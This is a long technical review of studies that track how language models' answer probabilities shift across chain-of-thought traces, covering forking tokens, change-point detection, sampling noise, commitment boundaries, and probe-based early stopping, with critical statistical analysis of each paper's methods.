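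The leading answer had a probability of only about 40% at the first token, but by the last token the wrong name had a probability of almost 100%. Measuring at only one of these points would have missed the change.

### Detecting change points automatically

To find such shifts without inspecting every graph, Bigelow and colleagues reduced the answer distribution at each position to a single number, its distance from the distribution at the start of the trace. They then fitted a Bayesian change-point model, which divides the resulting curve into segments and fits a straight line to each. The model estimates the probability of no breaks, one break, two breaks and so on. They counted a trace as having a change point if at least one break was more than nine times as probable as none. They call this ratio a Bayes factor, but it equals one only if both possibilities were equally likely beforehand.

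The share of traces with a change point ranged from 0% for CoinFlip, which asks whether a coin is still heads up after some people flip it, to 63% for LastLetter, which asks for the last letters of four names. It was 30% for AQuA and 27% for GSM8K, the two maths sets, 32% for HotpotQA, and 43% for MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects. These figures are rough because the researchers analysed only about 30 questions per task. For MMLU, the 95% interval runs from about 27% to 61%.

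Measuring how far the answer distribution has moved from its starting point can miss a complete reversal. If a trace begins with two answers at 50/50, then 80/20 and 20/80 are equally far from the start, so a jump from one to the other doesn't change the measured distance.

The detector also tends to find changes that aren't there, because the software rescales each curve before fitting it, which can make small fluctuations in a nearly flat curve look like breaks. To counter this, the researchers tuned a noise setting by hand and added a little random noise to the curves. They also chose the distance measure that best matched their impression of where the changes were. That is reasonable for finding dramatic examples, but it makes the percentages depend on their judgment. They report that 10 to 20 continuations per token gave nearly the same number of change points as 30, but they drew the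 smaller samples from the same 30 continuations, so the samples would partly agree even about false change points.

A second analysis in the paper is hard to reconcile with the first. It estimates the chance that a model writes the whole base path without drawing a token that drastically changes the answer distribution (by at least 42 percentage points if there are two possible answers). For CoinFlip, the average chance was 20%. But the researchers also report that most CoinFlip distributions hardly moved and the answer was certain from the beginning. If nearly all continuations from the start reach the same answer, the model can't have an 80% chance of drawing a token that makes that answer much less likely.

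### Resampling the same prefix

In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow and a mostly different team tested how much of the movement in these curves is noise. Silico, an autonomous AI agent from the company Goodfire, did the research and wrote the first draft under human direction. Two eight-billion-parameter models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, answered the 100 multiple-choice questions in tinyMMLU, a subset of MMLU.

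The model wrote 200 continuations for each plausible next token, except on two questions, where it wrote 1,000. The experiment sampled at every token of Llama's traces but only at every sentence of DeepSeek's, which are much longer. The models produced 1.77 billion tokens in total, or almost nine million per trace.

The noise model treats each continuation as one throw of a loaded die whose faces are the possible answers. If an experimenter draws *S* independent continuations from one prefix, the counts of the different answers follow a multinomial distribution. For an answer with true probability *p*, the standard error of its estimated share is

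√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*S*).

Halving the error therefore takes four times as many continuations.

To compare two estimated distributions, they use total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in each answer's probability. For example, the distance between 50/30/20 and 40/35/25 is (10 + 5 + 5)/2 = 10 percentage points, or 0.10. This is how much probability would have to move between answers to turn one distribution into the other.

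The researchers split the 1,000 continuations at each position into separate groups of equal size and measured the distance between the groups. Because the continuations share the same prefix, any distance between the groups is noise. On a log-log graph, multinomial noise should fall with a slope of −0.5 as the groups get larger, and the measured slope was −0.49. For the full set of 100 questions, the slopes were between −0.46 and −0.48, depending on the model and the calculation. The distances were within 2% of those in a simulation of pure multinomial noise.

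With 200 samples per estimate, estimates from separate runs differed by 0.0451 on average, and estimates from the same run by 0.0442. Both values are close to the difference of about 0.040 that chance alone would produce if the samples came from an even split between two answers. Because independent errors add as squares, any additional variation between runs would be only about one percentage point.

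However, the slope doesn't show whether the true curve is smooth, because independent draws from a fixed prefix must follow this law. Even if the true distribution changed sharply from one token to the next, agreement between repeated samples at each token would still improve at the same rate. The slope confirms only that the sampling worked as intended and that nothing else disturbed the counts.

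Identifying real changes requires comparing neighbouring prefixes. With 1,000 continuations at every token, most of the small wiggles in the curves disappear, leaving long stretches that are flat or drift slowly, with a few abrupt shifts between them. In a smaller analysis of the same question, with 20 continuations at every second token, it's hard to see which changes are real.

### What each sample size can detect

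At a prefix where two answers are equally likely, the standard error of each answer's estimated probability is 11 percentage points with 20 continuations and 3.5 with 200. The difference between two such prefixes has a standard error √2 times as large because both estimates contribute error.

| Continuations per prefix | Standard error at 50/50 (points) | Difference needed for one pair of prefixes (points) | Difference needed when checking 200 pairs (points) |
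|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12.5 | 35 | 65 |
| 20 | 11 | 31 | 58 |
| 30 | 9 | 25 | 47 |
| 100 | 5 | 14 | 26 |
| 200 | 3.5 | 10 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 4 | 8 |

The third column uses the ordinary 95% threshold. Applying it to 200 neighbouring pairs along a trace would produce about ten false alarms, so the last column uses a stricter threshold that keeps the chance of any false alarm at about 5%. A real change exactly as large as the threshold is still missed half the time. The table's figures are worst cases, because the error is smaller when one answer dominates. With a 95/5 split, 20 continuations have a standard error of about five points.

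Most published budgets are near the top of the table. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, discussed earlier, uses 16 continuations per prefix. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) also uses 16 by default and checks its results with 32. *Thought Anchors* (2025), a study of which reasoning sentences matter most, uses 100 per sentence.

The most common answer among 16 continuations can differ from one cut to the next even when the probability of each answer hasn't changed. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues record a switch whenever the most common answer changes between cuts, including changes into or out of a tie. If two answers each have a 50% chance at both cuts, two independent sets of 16 continuations produce a recorded switch 64% of the time. The rate falls to 45% when the split is 60/40, 14% at 70/30, and just over 1% at 80/20.

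Noise would therefore make traces with more evenly spread answers appear to switch more often, and their results fit this pattern. The combinations of model and task with the shortest traces had unusually spread-out answers and unusually frequent switches, while those with the highest accuracy had few of either. Real revisions could produce the same pattern, but estimating them would require subtracting the noise first. When the researchers raised the temperature, the answers spread out more but the switch rate changed less, which suggests that noise doesn't explain all of the switching.

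Similar arithmetic applies to a much longer trace in *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026). OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, an open model with 32 billion parameters, wrote about 67,000 characters of reasoning on a geometry problem. The paper estimates the chance of a correct answer from 16 continuations at each of 128 line breaks. The estimates swung between 0.62 and 1.00 in the first quarter of the trace, where the model repeatedly made and corrected mistakes in a calculation, and then settled at 1.00.

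A constant chance of 85% could produce the large early swings. At that rate, about 2% of estimates would be 0.62 or lower and 7% would be exactly 1.00. If a quarter of the line breaks fall in that part of the trace, at least one estimate of 0.62 or lower would appear about half the time. But noise can't explain the long run of perfect scores that follows. The data support a change from an unsettled answer to a settled one, but they don't show that each rise and fall along the way is real.

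### Smoothing without erasing the forks

If neighbouring prefixes have nearly the same answer distribution, an experimenter can combine their samples to reduce noise, which takes less compute than drawing more continuations. Ten neighbouring prefixes with 20 continuations each then give as good an estimate as one prefix with 200. But combining samples from both sides of an abrupt shift would make the shift look gradual.

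To avoid this, Bigelow and colleagues first divide each trace at its change points and then combine samples only within the resulting segments. They use an algorithm called PELT to find the division with the lowest total score, which is a measure of how badly the segments fit the answer counts plus a fixed penalty for every change point. A higher penalty produces fewer change points. Within each segment, the method averages the counts from neighbouring prefixes, giving the closest ones the most weight.

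The method chooses the penalty by cross-validation. With 20 continuations per prefix, it fits the curve to 16 and checks how well the fit predicts the other four, then repeats this with different groups of four and keeps the settings that predict best. This is less subjective than tuning by eye, but the number of change points still depends on the method as well as on the trace. In one case, the researchers found that a software library had silently replaced their multinomial cost with a simpler one, which changed how many segments it detected.

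Smoothing helped most when there were few samples. For Llama, with measurements at every token, it made 5 continuations per prefix about as accurate as 110 unsmoothed ones. The reported gain was 7.3-fold with 30 continuations and 1.6-fold with 100. These figures must be approximate, because they would make 30 smoothed continuations as accurate as 219 unsmoothed ones, but 100 as accurate as only 160.

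This is better evidence of smooth curves than the slope of −0.49. If each token changed the answer distribution substantially, combining samples from neighbouring prefixes would make the estimates worse. Drift within the segments also seems slight. When the researchers treated every segment as flat, Llama's average error with 30 continuations rose by only 0.002. This may be partly because many questions have one dominant answer throughout, and their traces would be flat whether or not answers usually change smoothly.

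Smoothing works less well at abrupt shifts. It improves the estimates near shifts of at least 0.10, but the advantage disappears when the threshold is raised to 0.15 (35 questions), and at 0.20 (21 questions) the smoothed estimates are slightly worse than the raw ones. One possible reason is that many of the smallest apparent shifts are noise. With 200 continuations per prefix, the estimates for two neighbouring prefixes that are both truly at 50/50 will differ by 0.10 or more about 5% of the time, and smoothing removes such differences well. A difference of 0.20 is four standard errors, so chance rarely produces it.

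Another risk is measuring at too few points. With 30 continuations per prefix, the average error around forks was 0.067 when the researchers sampled at every fourth token, 0.094 at every eighth and 0.159 at every sixteenth. Spacing wider than that barely increased the error, because the analysis was already missing the fork altogether. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues also measure at every sixteenth token, which makes it hard to distinguish a jump at one token from a change over a whole sentence.

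Even a large, well-measured shift may not reflect a change of answer. In one DeepSeek example, the error around the fork was 0.272 with simple smoothing and 0.009 when the method first divided the trace at its change points. The method clearly worked here, but the fork is the point where continuations stop giving an answer, which the experiment classifies as "Other". DeepSeek's continuations had a limit of 1,536 tokens, and a model that reaches the limit before answering could produce this kind of shift.

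The findings come from small models, multiple-choice questions and fairly short texts (Llama's continuations had a limit of 400 tokens). Current reasoning models often write much more, which gives them more opportunities to correct an early mistake. The researchers also developed the smoothing method on only two questions from one model. On those questions, its 90% credible intervals, which should contain the true value 90% of the time, contained the reference value only 48% to 64% of the time. The researchers recommend using the estimates without the intervals, so checking whether a particular shift is real still requires many samples on both sides of it.

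The base path is also unusual because it comes from greedy decoding, while the continuations are sampled at a temperature of 1.0. Ordinary sampled traces may therefore pass through forks that the greedy trace avoids, and the greedy trace doesn't show how many.

### Changes of mode and decisive pieces of text

A change point could mark a switch between two answering modes, or just the place where the model happened to write something important. In the actress example, the second explanation is enough. Before token 34, the answer distribution was an average over continuations that named different actresses. Once "Mia" was in the text, only continuations about Mia Sara remained likely. The model could have worked the same way before and after that token.

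In some cases the important text is the answer itself. On a physics question from MMLU, GPT-3.5's distribution stayed uncertain for most of the trace and then collapsed when the model wrote "a = 9.8 m/s²". The first digit had a 54% chance of being 9 and a 29% chance of being 8, and the equation in the previous sentence gave 8.9, which was another of the options. Many of the LastLetter change points also came at the final answer. These changes were abrupt, but they happened because the model drew an answer at random and wrote it down.

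Other forks are less obvious. On a GSM8K question about electricity use, the most probable answer was $3,528 if the model opened a bracket at one point and $504 if it wrote "by" instead. The correct answer was 21. A bracket has no bearing on the arithmetic, but it may lead to a different kind of sentence and so to a different calculation. To test this, an experimenter could keep the bracket but follow it with the sentence that usually comes after "by". If the answers then match those of the "by" branch, the difference came from the sentence rather than the bracket itself.

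Li, Karan and Chen (2025), in *Blink of an eye*, prove that abrupt shifts arise under very general conditions when a model's text narrows from a larger set of possible outputs to a smaller one. As an illustration, they had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fill in blanks in sentences such as "The (Pirate/Ninja) jumped across the ship." They then truncated the completed text at different points, let the model finish it again and measured how often it made the same choices. The probability jumped exactly where the text first revealed a choice, for instance at the "P" of "Pirate". The curve had the same shape as a change point in a reasoning trace, even though the task required no reasoning.

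One of their theoretical examples shows that real modes don't have to produce a jump either. It has a strong solver, which takes a step in the right direction with probability 0.5 + Δ, and a weak one, which does so with probability 0.5 − Δ. The solver stays the same throughout, but it takes on the order of 1/Δ² steps to tell from the text which one it is. That is around six steps if Δ is 0.4 and around a hundred if Δ is 0.1, and in the second case the answer distribution changes gradually over all hundred. The sharpness of a change is therefore a poor guide to whether there are modes behind it.

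Li and colleagues also looked for abrupt shifts in ordinary reasoning, using three models, seven sets of questions and 100 continuations at each cut. They counted a jump whenever the probability of reaching the original answer rose by more than 50 percentage points from one cut to the next. On MATH, a set of competition problems, jumps occurred in 42.2% of traces from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 30.2% from Phi-3-7B-Instruct and 16.6% from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. A rise of 50 points is at least seven standard errors at this sample size, so sampling noise can't account for these jumps. However, they truncated the traces by a percentage of their length, so a jump may stretch over many tokens.

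Traces with a jump were also less accurate, by 41 points for Llama on MATH. Differences between questions offer a simpler explanation than sudden shifts causing mistakes. The probability of a trace's own answer always ends near certainty, so an answer that starts at 20% has to climb a long way, while one that starts at 90% can't rise by 50 points unless it first falls. Answers that start at 20% are more common on difficult questions, where models also make more mistakes.

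Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, found tentative evidence that something inside the model changes too. They tried to steer Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct towards a chosen answer by altering its activations. In their main example, this worked fairly well until the token at which the answer distribution shifted, and hardly at all after it. But they studied only four questions, and the token in the example was the word "loss" in a problem about profit and loss. The intervention may have failed just because that word was now in the text and the model continued from it.

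### Why a single trace isn't enough

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue that a single trace can't show what caused an answer, because the model could have written many others. A sentence just before the answer may look decisive when earlier text had already determined it. When a model screened job applicants, the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99% of the time but had almost no effect of its own. If an experimenter deletes a sentence, the model may also write the same thing again a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore compare many continuations that contain a statement with many that don't.

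One of their experiments produced gradual changes where a two-mode account would predict jumps. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." For each of 40 questions on which the hint made the wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely, they picked a trace that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the question, kept the first sentence of the trace and sampled 100 free continuations. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three and so on to the end.

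The more of the trace they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, even though it could no longer see the hint. The increase was usually gradual and didn't come from any one sentence. Macar and colleagues conclude that the hint nudges many small decisions, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often introduces a second thought in these traces, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint. *Thought Branches*, in the version published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, describes this influence as "smooth and cumulative", in contrast to "single-step pivots".

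With 100 continuations, a change of less than about 14 points between two neighbouring sentences could be noise. The experiment can therefore rule out one large jump in most of these traces, but it can't distinguish steady drift from a series of small jumps. The researchers chose the traces by hand and included only those that ended in the hinted answer, so some increase was inevitable, but it didn't have to be gradual. A gradual increase is hard to explain if the model switches from an open question to a settled answer in a single step.

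The abrupt shifts in *Forking Fast* don't contradict this result, since an unmentioned hint may work differently from a name or number that the model writes down. But that experiment has only one base path per question, so if a trace has a fork, we can't tell whether the question tends to produce forks or this trace happened to reach one. Separating the two would require sampling several base paths per question, at the same temperature as the continuations, and repeating the whole analysis on each. At almost nine million tokens per trace, ten base paths for each of the 100 questions would take about nine billion tokens per model.

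## Sudden jumps in answer confidence

Forcing an answer takes far fewer tokens than sampling hundreds of continuations, so researchers can do it on thousands of traces. Scalena and colleagues did this and recorded the model's answer and confidence at each cut. They found the sudden shift to a stable answer described earlier, and also that the text after the shift hardly affects the answer. This is the strongest evidence so far from forced answers for two answering modes.

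They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B-A4B-it on MATH-500 (500 competition maths problems), AIME 2025, GPQA-Diamond and ZebraLogic (logic puzzles that take many deductions). For each question they sampled 8 or 16 traces at temperature 0.7. They then cut each trace after every sentence and forced a greedy answer with a suffix such as "Therefore, the final answer is".

### Step confidence and the commitment boundary

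Step confidence, *p*ᵢ, is the probability of the model's most likely first answer token after sentence *i*. The value without any reasoning is *p*₀, and the value after the full trace is *p*ₙ. A threshold halfway between *p*₀ and *p*ₙ separates three stages:

- **No-guess:** confidence is at or below the threshold.
- **Mid-guess:** confidence is above the threshold, but the answer differs from the final one.
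- **Final-guess:** confidence is above the threshold and the answer matches the final one.

The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest single rise, *p*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ₋₁.

An appendix to the paper defines step confidence differently, as the probability of the first token of the final answer. The two definitions can put the boundary in different places, as these invented numbers for the train question show (assuming that each number is a single token):

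| Last sentence kept | Most likely answer | Its probability | Probability of 115 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (no reasoning) | 135 | 40% | 20% |
| From 14:50 to 17:05 is 2 hours 15 minutes. | 135 | 45% | 20% |
| That makes 135 minutes. | 135 | 90% | 5% |
| The train stood still for 20 of them. | 115 | 75% | 75% |
| So it moved for 135 − 20 = 115 minutes. | 115 | 98% | 98% |
| Check: 115 + 20 = 135. | 115 | 99% | 99% |

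The first definition puts the boundary at the second sentence, where the model becomes confident of a wrong answer, and the second definition puts it at the third sentence. The paper's results seem to mix the two definitions. Mid-guesses make sense only under the first, because a model that gave its final answer a high probability would give that answer instead. But the claim that the final answer emerges suddenly depends on the second.

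Both definitions use only the first token, which different answers can share (49 and 420 may both begin with the token "4"). The researchers discard traces with such collisions, which make up about 9% of traces overall but 57% of gemma's 90 traces on AIME 2025. In every discarded trace, the model gave a different answer along the way, so discarding them makes the remaining traces look more settled.

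### Two clusters and one large step

For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, Scalena and colleagues rescaled each trace so that *p*₀ became 0 and *p*ₙ became 1. Most of the rescaled values were close to 0 or 1. In the median trace, the largest rise was 4.6 times the second largest (95% interval 4.3 to 4.9, from 3,119 traces). They conclude that in most traces a single sentence takes the model from no guess to its final answer. Both results come from this one model and dataset.

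Across all models and tasks, the boundary was on average closer to the middle of the trace than to the end. It came much earlier for gemma than for gpt-oss, and in the most extreme case 87% of the tokens came after it. In every trace analysed, confidence stayed above the halfway threshold from the boundary onwards. The paper calls the text after the boundary "epiphenomenal", a broader term than "performative", which *Reasoning Theater* (2026) uses.

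However, they dropped every trace in which the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, and every trace in which reasoning raised the correct answer's probability by less than 50 percentage points. This guaranteed that the probability started low and ended high in each remaining trace, and that one step would have the largest increase.

The selection also removed every trace that began and ended with the same answer, which are the traces where a stable mode would appear. If that answer was right, the model didn't need the reasoning, and if it was wrong, the correct answer never gained 50 points. The experiment can therefore show how an answer forms when reasoning changes it, but it can't compare stable questions with switching ones.

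Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, tracked the probability of the final answer without the filter that Scalena and colleagues used. Their questions were multiple-choice, mostly of kinds where reasoning seldom improves accuracy. The probability was usually flat for ordinary chat models and often flat for the reasoning model Qwen3-32B. In distilled models, which learn from text written by a stronger reasoning model, it rose clearly and often jumped near the end of the trace, frequently at the last step. Distilled models changed their initial answer in 65% of cases. The other reasoning models did so in only 24%, so the remaining 76% of their cases would have failed the filter.

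### A steady rise also produces two clusters

Confidence can cluster near 0 and 1 without any jump. Suppose reasoning adds the same amount of evidence for the final answer with every sentence. A natural scale for this is log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), which is zero at 50%. If the log-odds rise steadily from −6 to +6, the probability changes as follows:

| Share of the trace read | 0% | 17% | 33% | 50% | 67% | 83% | 100% |
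|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −6 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Probability | 0.2% | 1.8% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% | 99.8% |

The probability is below 0.1 when the log-odds are below −2.2, and above 0.9 when they are above 2.2, so the trace spends 2 × (6 − 2.2)/12, or about 63%, of its steps in these two ranges. A histogram of the probabilities would show a tall bar at each end and low bars between them, even though the process stayed the same throughout.

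This model also reproduces other findings. The probability rises fastest at 50%, so it stays above 50% after the steepest rise. The boundary can also come early. If the log-odds rise from −2 to +10, they cross zero a sixth of the way through the trace, which is within gemma's range.

The 4.6 ratio is better evidence of a jump. In a trace of 30 sentences with equal steps in log-odds from −6 to +6, the largest rise in probability is at most 1.04 times the second largest. (Very short traces are an exception, since three equal steps give a ratio of 6.5.) The sentences in gpt-oss's traces must therefore contribute very unequal amounts.

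But a ratio of 4.6 can arise without a leap from no guess to near certainty. Suppose 29 of the 30 sentences each add 0.36 to the log-odds and one sentence in the middle adds 1.4. That sentence raises the probability from about 33% to 67%, a rise about 4.6 times the next largest. It has only about four times the usual effect on the log-odds, and some sentences in a solution are surely four times as informative as others. *PACR* (2025) describes a similar pattern, with confidence in the correct answer climbing over many steps and occasionally spiking. In its example, the spike comes when the model introduces Vieta's formulas, which relate an equation's coefficients to its solutions.

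A better test would compare the boundary step with other steps on the log-odds scale. Lam-Muir (2026), in *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, made a similar comparison in a 30-million-parameter model that reasons through repeated internal passes instead of in writing. When the correct answer first became the highest-scoring one, its score relative to the closest alternative changed by a median of 7.96 on a logarithmic scale. In 90% of the 71 passes that started about as close to the threshold but didn't cross it, the change was 3.15 or less. Steps that cross a threshold are bound to be larger than those that don't, but a change of 7.96 is far more than crossing required. A similar comparison on written reasoning would show whether the boundary is more than the steepest part of a smooth increase.

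Free continuations give mixed results, in line with the change points in the previous section. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) sampled 50 continuations after each step and called a climb in confidence sudden if one step covered at least half of it. In thinking mode, Qwen3-1.7B reached its wrong answers gradually in 59% of cases and suddenly in 24%. With thinking switched off, sudden climbs were more common than gradual ones. Du and colleagues also warn that their change-point detector often mistakes a gradual climb for a jump. It picked out a decisive step in 81% of simulated climbs spread evenly over five steps.

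### Changing the numbers before and after the boundary

If the text after the boundary has no effect, damaging it shouldn't change the answer. Scalena and colleagues tested this on gpt-oss-20b's AIME 2025 traces by adding a random nonzero offset between −5 and +5 to some of the numbers, then forcing the model to answer again.

| Share of numbers changed | Answer survives changes before the boundary | Answer survives changes after the boundary |
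|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The two columns aren't comparable because the model reads different amounts of text in each. When the changes come before the boundary, it reads only the damaged prefix, but when they come after, it reads the whole trace, including an undamaged prefix that is enough to produce the answer by itself. Suppose each half of a trace states the answer once and the two statements matter equally. Changes in the second half would leave one intact copy, while changes in the first half could ruin the only copy the model reads.

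The results before the boundary are also close to what a simple process would produce. If the answer survives only when two particular numbers are both unchanged, it survives 0.8² = 64% of the time when 20% of the numbers change, and 0.5² = 25% of the time when half change. The observed figures are 61% and 27%. The early text may therefore matter mainly because it contains one or two key values that the model copies or combines when it has to answer.

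A fairer comparison would keep the full trace both times and change as many numbers before the boundary as after it. It would also help to separate the traces in which the boundary sentence states the answer outright, since a sudden rise in confidence there could mean only that the model can now copy the answer.

The 72% figure is also evidence against the claim that later text has little or no influence. Even when the prefix was sufficient and undamaged, changing half of the later numbers altered the forced answer in 28% of runs. A model that kept reasoning might recover from the same damage. When Zhou and colleagues inserted a false correction, most forced answers changed, but nearly all free continuations recovered.

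### Wrong guesses along the way

How often a model seems to change its answer depends heavily on the confidence threshold. Of 4,366 gpt-oss-20b traces on MATH-500, 41% contained at least one mid-guess above the threshold. Without the threshold, 89% contained at least one, and 35% contained four or more. Many of the additional mid-guesses could be the low-confidence placeholders that Mo and colleagues describe.

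Even a high-confidence answer may not be final. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) tested five models on five sets of questions, forcing an answer after every step and taking the first one with a confidence above 0.95. On average, that answer was wrong in 44% of cases, although some of those traces would have ended with a wrong answer anyway.

Traces with mid-guesses averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for traces that went straight to the final answer. Scalena and colleagues take mid-guesses as evidence that the model is really weighing alternatives. But a longer trace has more sentences, and therefore more cuts at which a wrong answer can appear, so some of the difference in length would exist even if the model were not weighing alternatives.

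Separate traces of the same question often contain the same wrong guesses. For each pair of traces, the researchers divided the number of guesses in both by the number in either. The median was 0.71, about what two traces would score if they shared five of seven distinct guesses. Independent random errors wouldn't coincide so often, so each question seems to have its own tempting wrong answers.

Some of the overlap may come from the shared starting point, though. All traces of a question start from the same prompt, where greedy decoding always gives the same answer, and the filter ensures that this answer is wrong. If that answer persists through the first few sentences, the traces will give the same wrong answer there even if their reasoning differs.

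The timing of the guesses fits this explanation. The position of a recurring guess had a median standard deviation of 0.005, or half a percent of the trace. Shuffling positions between problems raised this only to 0.011. Two points placed at random in a trace would typically have a standard deviation of about 0.15, so most of the guesses in this comparison must lie in the same narrow part of every trace, probably the beginning.

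### Predicting the stages from activations

Scalena and colleagues also trained small networks, called attention probes, to predict the three stages from the model's activations. A probe reads activations only from the ends of the current sentence and several earlier ones, so it can run while the model is writing. They trained the probes on some of the MATH-500 questions and tested them on others and on the remaining three datasets. To reduce false alarms, they counted a detection only after two final-guess predictions in a row.

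| Model (tested on MATH-500) | Detection rate | Exactly at the boundary | Median delay, as a share of the trace | Median tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 92% | 27% | 9% | 35% |
| gemma-4-26B-A4B-it | 62% | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| Qwen3-14B | 98% | 4% | 19% | 48% |

The detection rate apparently counts any detection at or after the boundary, however late, although the paper says it counts only those at the boundary or within two sentences after it. In an appendix, one gpt-oss probe fires too early in 6.87% of traces, detects the boundary in 93.13% and never misses it. These figures add up to 100%, so detections more than two sentences late are not counted separately. The probes can evidently tell a later part of the trace from an earlier one, but they seldom find the exact sentence.

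They are still useful for saving tokens. Stopping gpt-oss at the first final-guess prediction on MATH-500 kept 89% of its full accuracy and saved 39% of the reasoning tokens. Waiting for five such predictions in a row kept 98% and saved 26%. On the other three datasets, the same probe saved between 6% and 35% of the tokens, and accuracy fell by at most 11 points (from 97% to 86% on ZebraLogic). Stopping this way worked better than cutting every trace at a fixed percentage of its length, so the activations do contain information about how far a particular trace has progressed.

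A single drifting process would also leave such information in the activations, and a probe could just be detecting that the answer was already in the text. The training labels also come from forced answers, so if the request for an answer makes the model guess partway through its reasoning, the probe learns to predict that guess.

### Late commitment in addition problems

In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Niall Dalton found that answers settle late. He tested three versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, from successive stages of its training, on 77 addition problems with four or six digits. Each version wrote a trace for every problem, then read growing prefixes of all three versions' traces and was forced to answer at each cut, using greedy decoding.

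Dalton counts an answer as committed from the first cut after which every forced answer is correct. He reports the results separately for each combination of writer, reader and number of digits:

| Share of the trace read | Committed answers, from the lowest group to the highest |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0% to 18.8% |
| 80% | 0% to 44.4% |
| 100% | 40.0% to 84.4% |

In traces that ended correctly, the models often gave the right sum when forced to answer before any reasoning. They usually failed in the middle of the trace and recovered near the end.

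Working through addition column by column explains much of this pattern. A model may be able to answer 367 + 485 at once. But if it writes out the steps, and has just written that 7 + 5 is 12, so it puts down 2 and carries 1, the text contains several partial results but not the sum, 852. An answer forced at that point may repeat one of those partial results. The complete sum appears only after the last column, close to the end of the trace. In a competition problem, a model can reach the final value much earlier and spend the rest of the trace checking it.

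Dalton warns that unfinished text can push the model towards partial results while it still has the information it needs, so a wrong answer doesn't show that the model has lost the right one. On that reading, the dip in the middle comes from how the answer is elicited, and the model might well reach the right sum if it could continue freely from the same cut.

The choice of traces matters too. On a wider set of additions with two, four or six digits, the three versions answered between 79% and 87% correctly without reasoning, counting only problems where they finished their responses. Scalena and colleagues would have dropped the traces for the problems answered correctly, while Dalton keeps them. He also keeps traces that end with a wrong sum, and a model given such a trace usually repeats the mistake. He gave ten of these traces to two versions that could both solve the problems without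 reasoning, and one repeated the wrong sum all ten times and the other seven times. In the lowest group, only 40% of answers were committed at the end, so the share at the halfway point couldn't have been higher than 40%, however early the answers settled.

Dalton's definition is also strict, because one wrong answer late in a trace means the model doesn't count as committed at any earlier point. Similar traces in his paper have about 28 reasoning steps. If a model had settled on the right answer from the start but still gave a wrong one at 5% of cuts, only 0.95¹⁴, or 49%, of its traces would count as committed halfway through. The observed shares are well below that, so occasional wrong answers can't be the whole explanation.

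Strictness is probably not the main reason for the disagreement either. In the traces that Scalena and colleagues kept, confidence stayed high after the boundary and nearly all the later answers matched the final one, so most of those traces would also pass a strict test soon after the boundary. The selection of traces and the kind of task seem to matter more. An experimenter could separate these two factors by running gpt-oss-20b on both additions and competition problems, keeping every trace and calculating both boundaries for each. If the additions still settled late by the largest-rise measure, the kind of task would be the cause.

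## Stable answers from unfinished reasoning

Mo and colleagues tested thousands of traces and found that models often give the same forced answer at several cuts in a row and later abandon it. This is evidence against the assumption that a model repeating an answer has finished working out the question. Some early-stopping methods depend on that assumption, and Liu and Wang's report that answers converge well before the end of a trace seems to support it.

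### Frozen traces and the first agreement

For each problem, Mo and colleagues had the model write one complete trace. They then went back to every 64th token, added a short request for a final answer, and gave the model up to 32 tokens to reply. Because the trace was already fixed when they collected these answers, they could compare different stopping rules on the same traces.

The main tests used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B on three sets of competition maths problems (MATH-500, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024), with three random seeds each. That makes 18 combinations of model, problem set and seed.

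The most detailed results come from the DeepSeek model, which wrote three traces for each of the 500 problems in MATH-500. Mo and colleagues looked for the first point in each trace at which three consecutive forced answers agreed and contained no hesitation word such as "wait" or "but". They found one in 1,477 of the 1,500 traces. The agreed answer was correct 50.5% of the time, compared with 90.7% for the completed traces.

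In 736 of the traces, the model gave the same answer three times in a row and later abandoned it. Of these, 84.2% still ended with the correct answer. Given the overall accuracy, the other 764 must have been correct about 97% of the time, so the traces with an abandoned answer probably came from harder problems.

Only 186 traces had the same answer at every cut where the model gave one, and 97.8% of those were correct. A stable answering mode would produce traces like these, but so would easy problems. Mo and colleagues also report that when the last five forced answers agreed, the answer was correct 90.4% of the time. That is no better than the 90.7% for all traces, so agreement at the end is little evidence of correctness unless the answers have agreed from the beginning.

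Early agreement was the least reliable. Mo and colleagues repeated the analysis on 684 traces from all 18 combinations, ignoring hesitation words. Half of the traces first reached agreement within the first tenth of their length. Those early answers were correct 27.5% of the time, while the final answers to the same problems were correct 85.2% of the time.

One trace shows how a model can repeat an answer it never worked out. The problem gives the sine of one angle as 7/25 and asks for the cosine of another, which is −24/25. The model answered 0 at the first 27 cuts, up to token 1,728 of 3,683. Then it mostly answered "B", although the problem had no lettered options, and it gave −24/25 consistently only at the last seven cuts. The full trajectory has six switches. Hold-for-3 smoothing would reduce them to two, from 0 to B and from B to −24/25, but neither looks like a revised conclusion.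 The model probably had no answer for most of the trace and gave something plausible instead.

### Asking the same question in different words

To test how much the wording of the request affects the answer, Mo and colleagues forced two answers from every prefix with two differently worded requests. The two answers differed 54% of the time in the first tenth of a trace and 16% of the time in the final third. Across all 46,360 prefixes, the two wordings differed in accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, so neither was defective.

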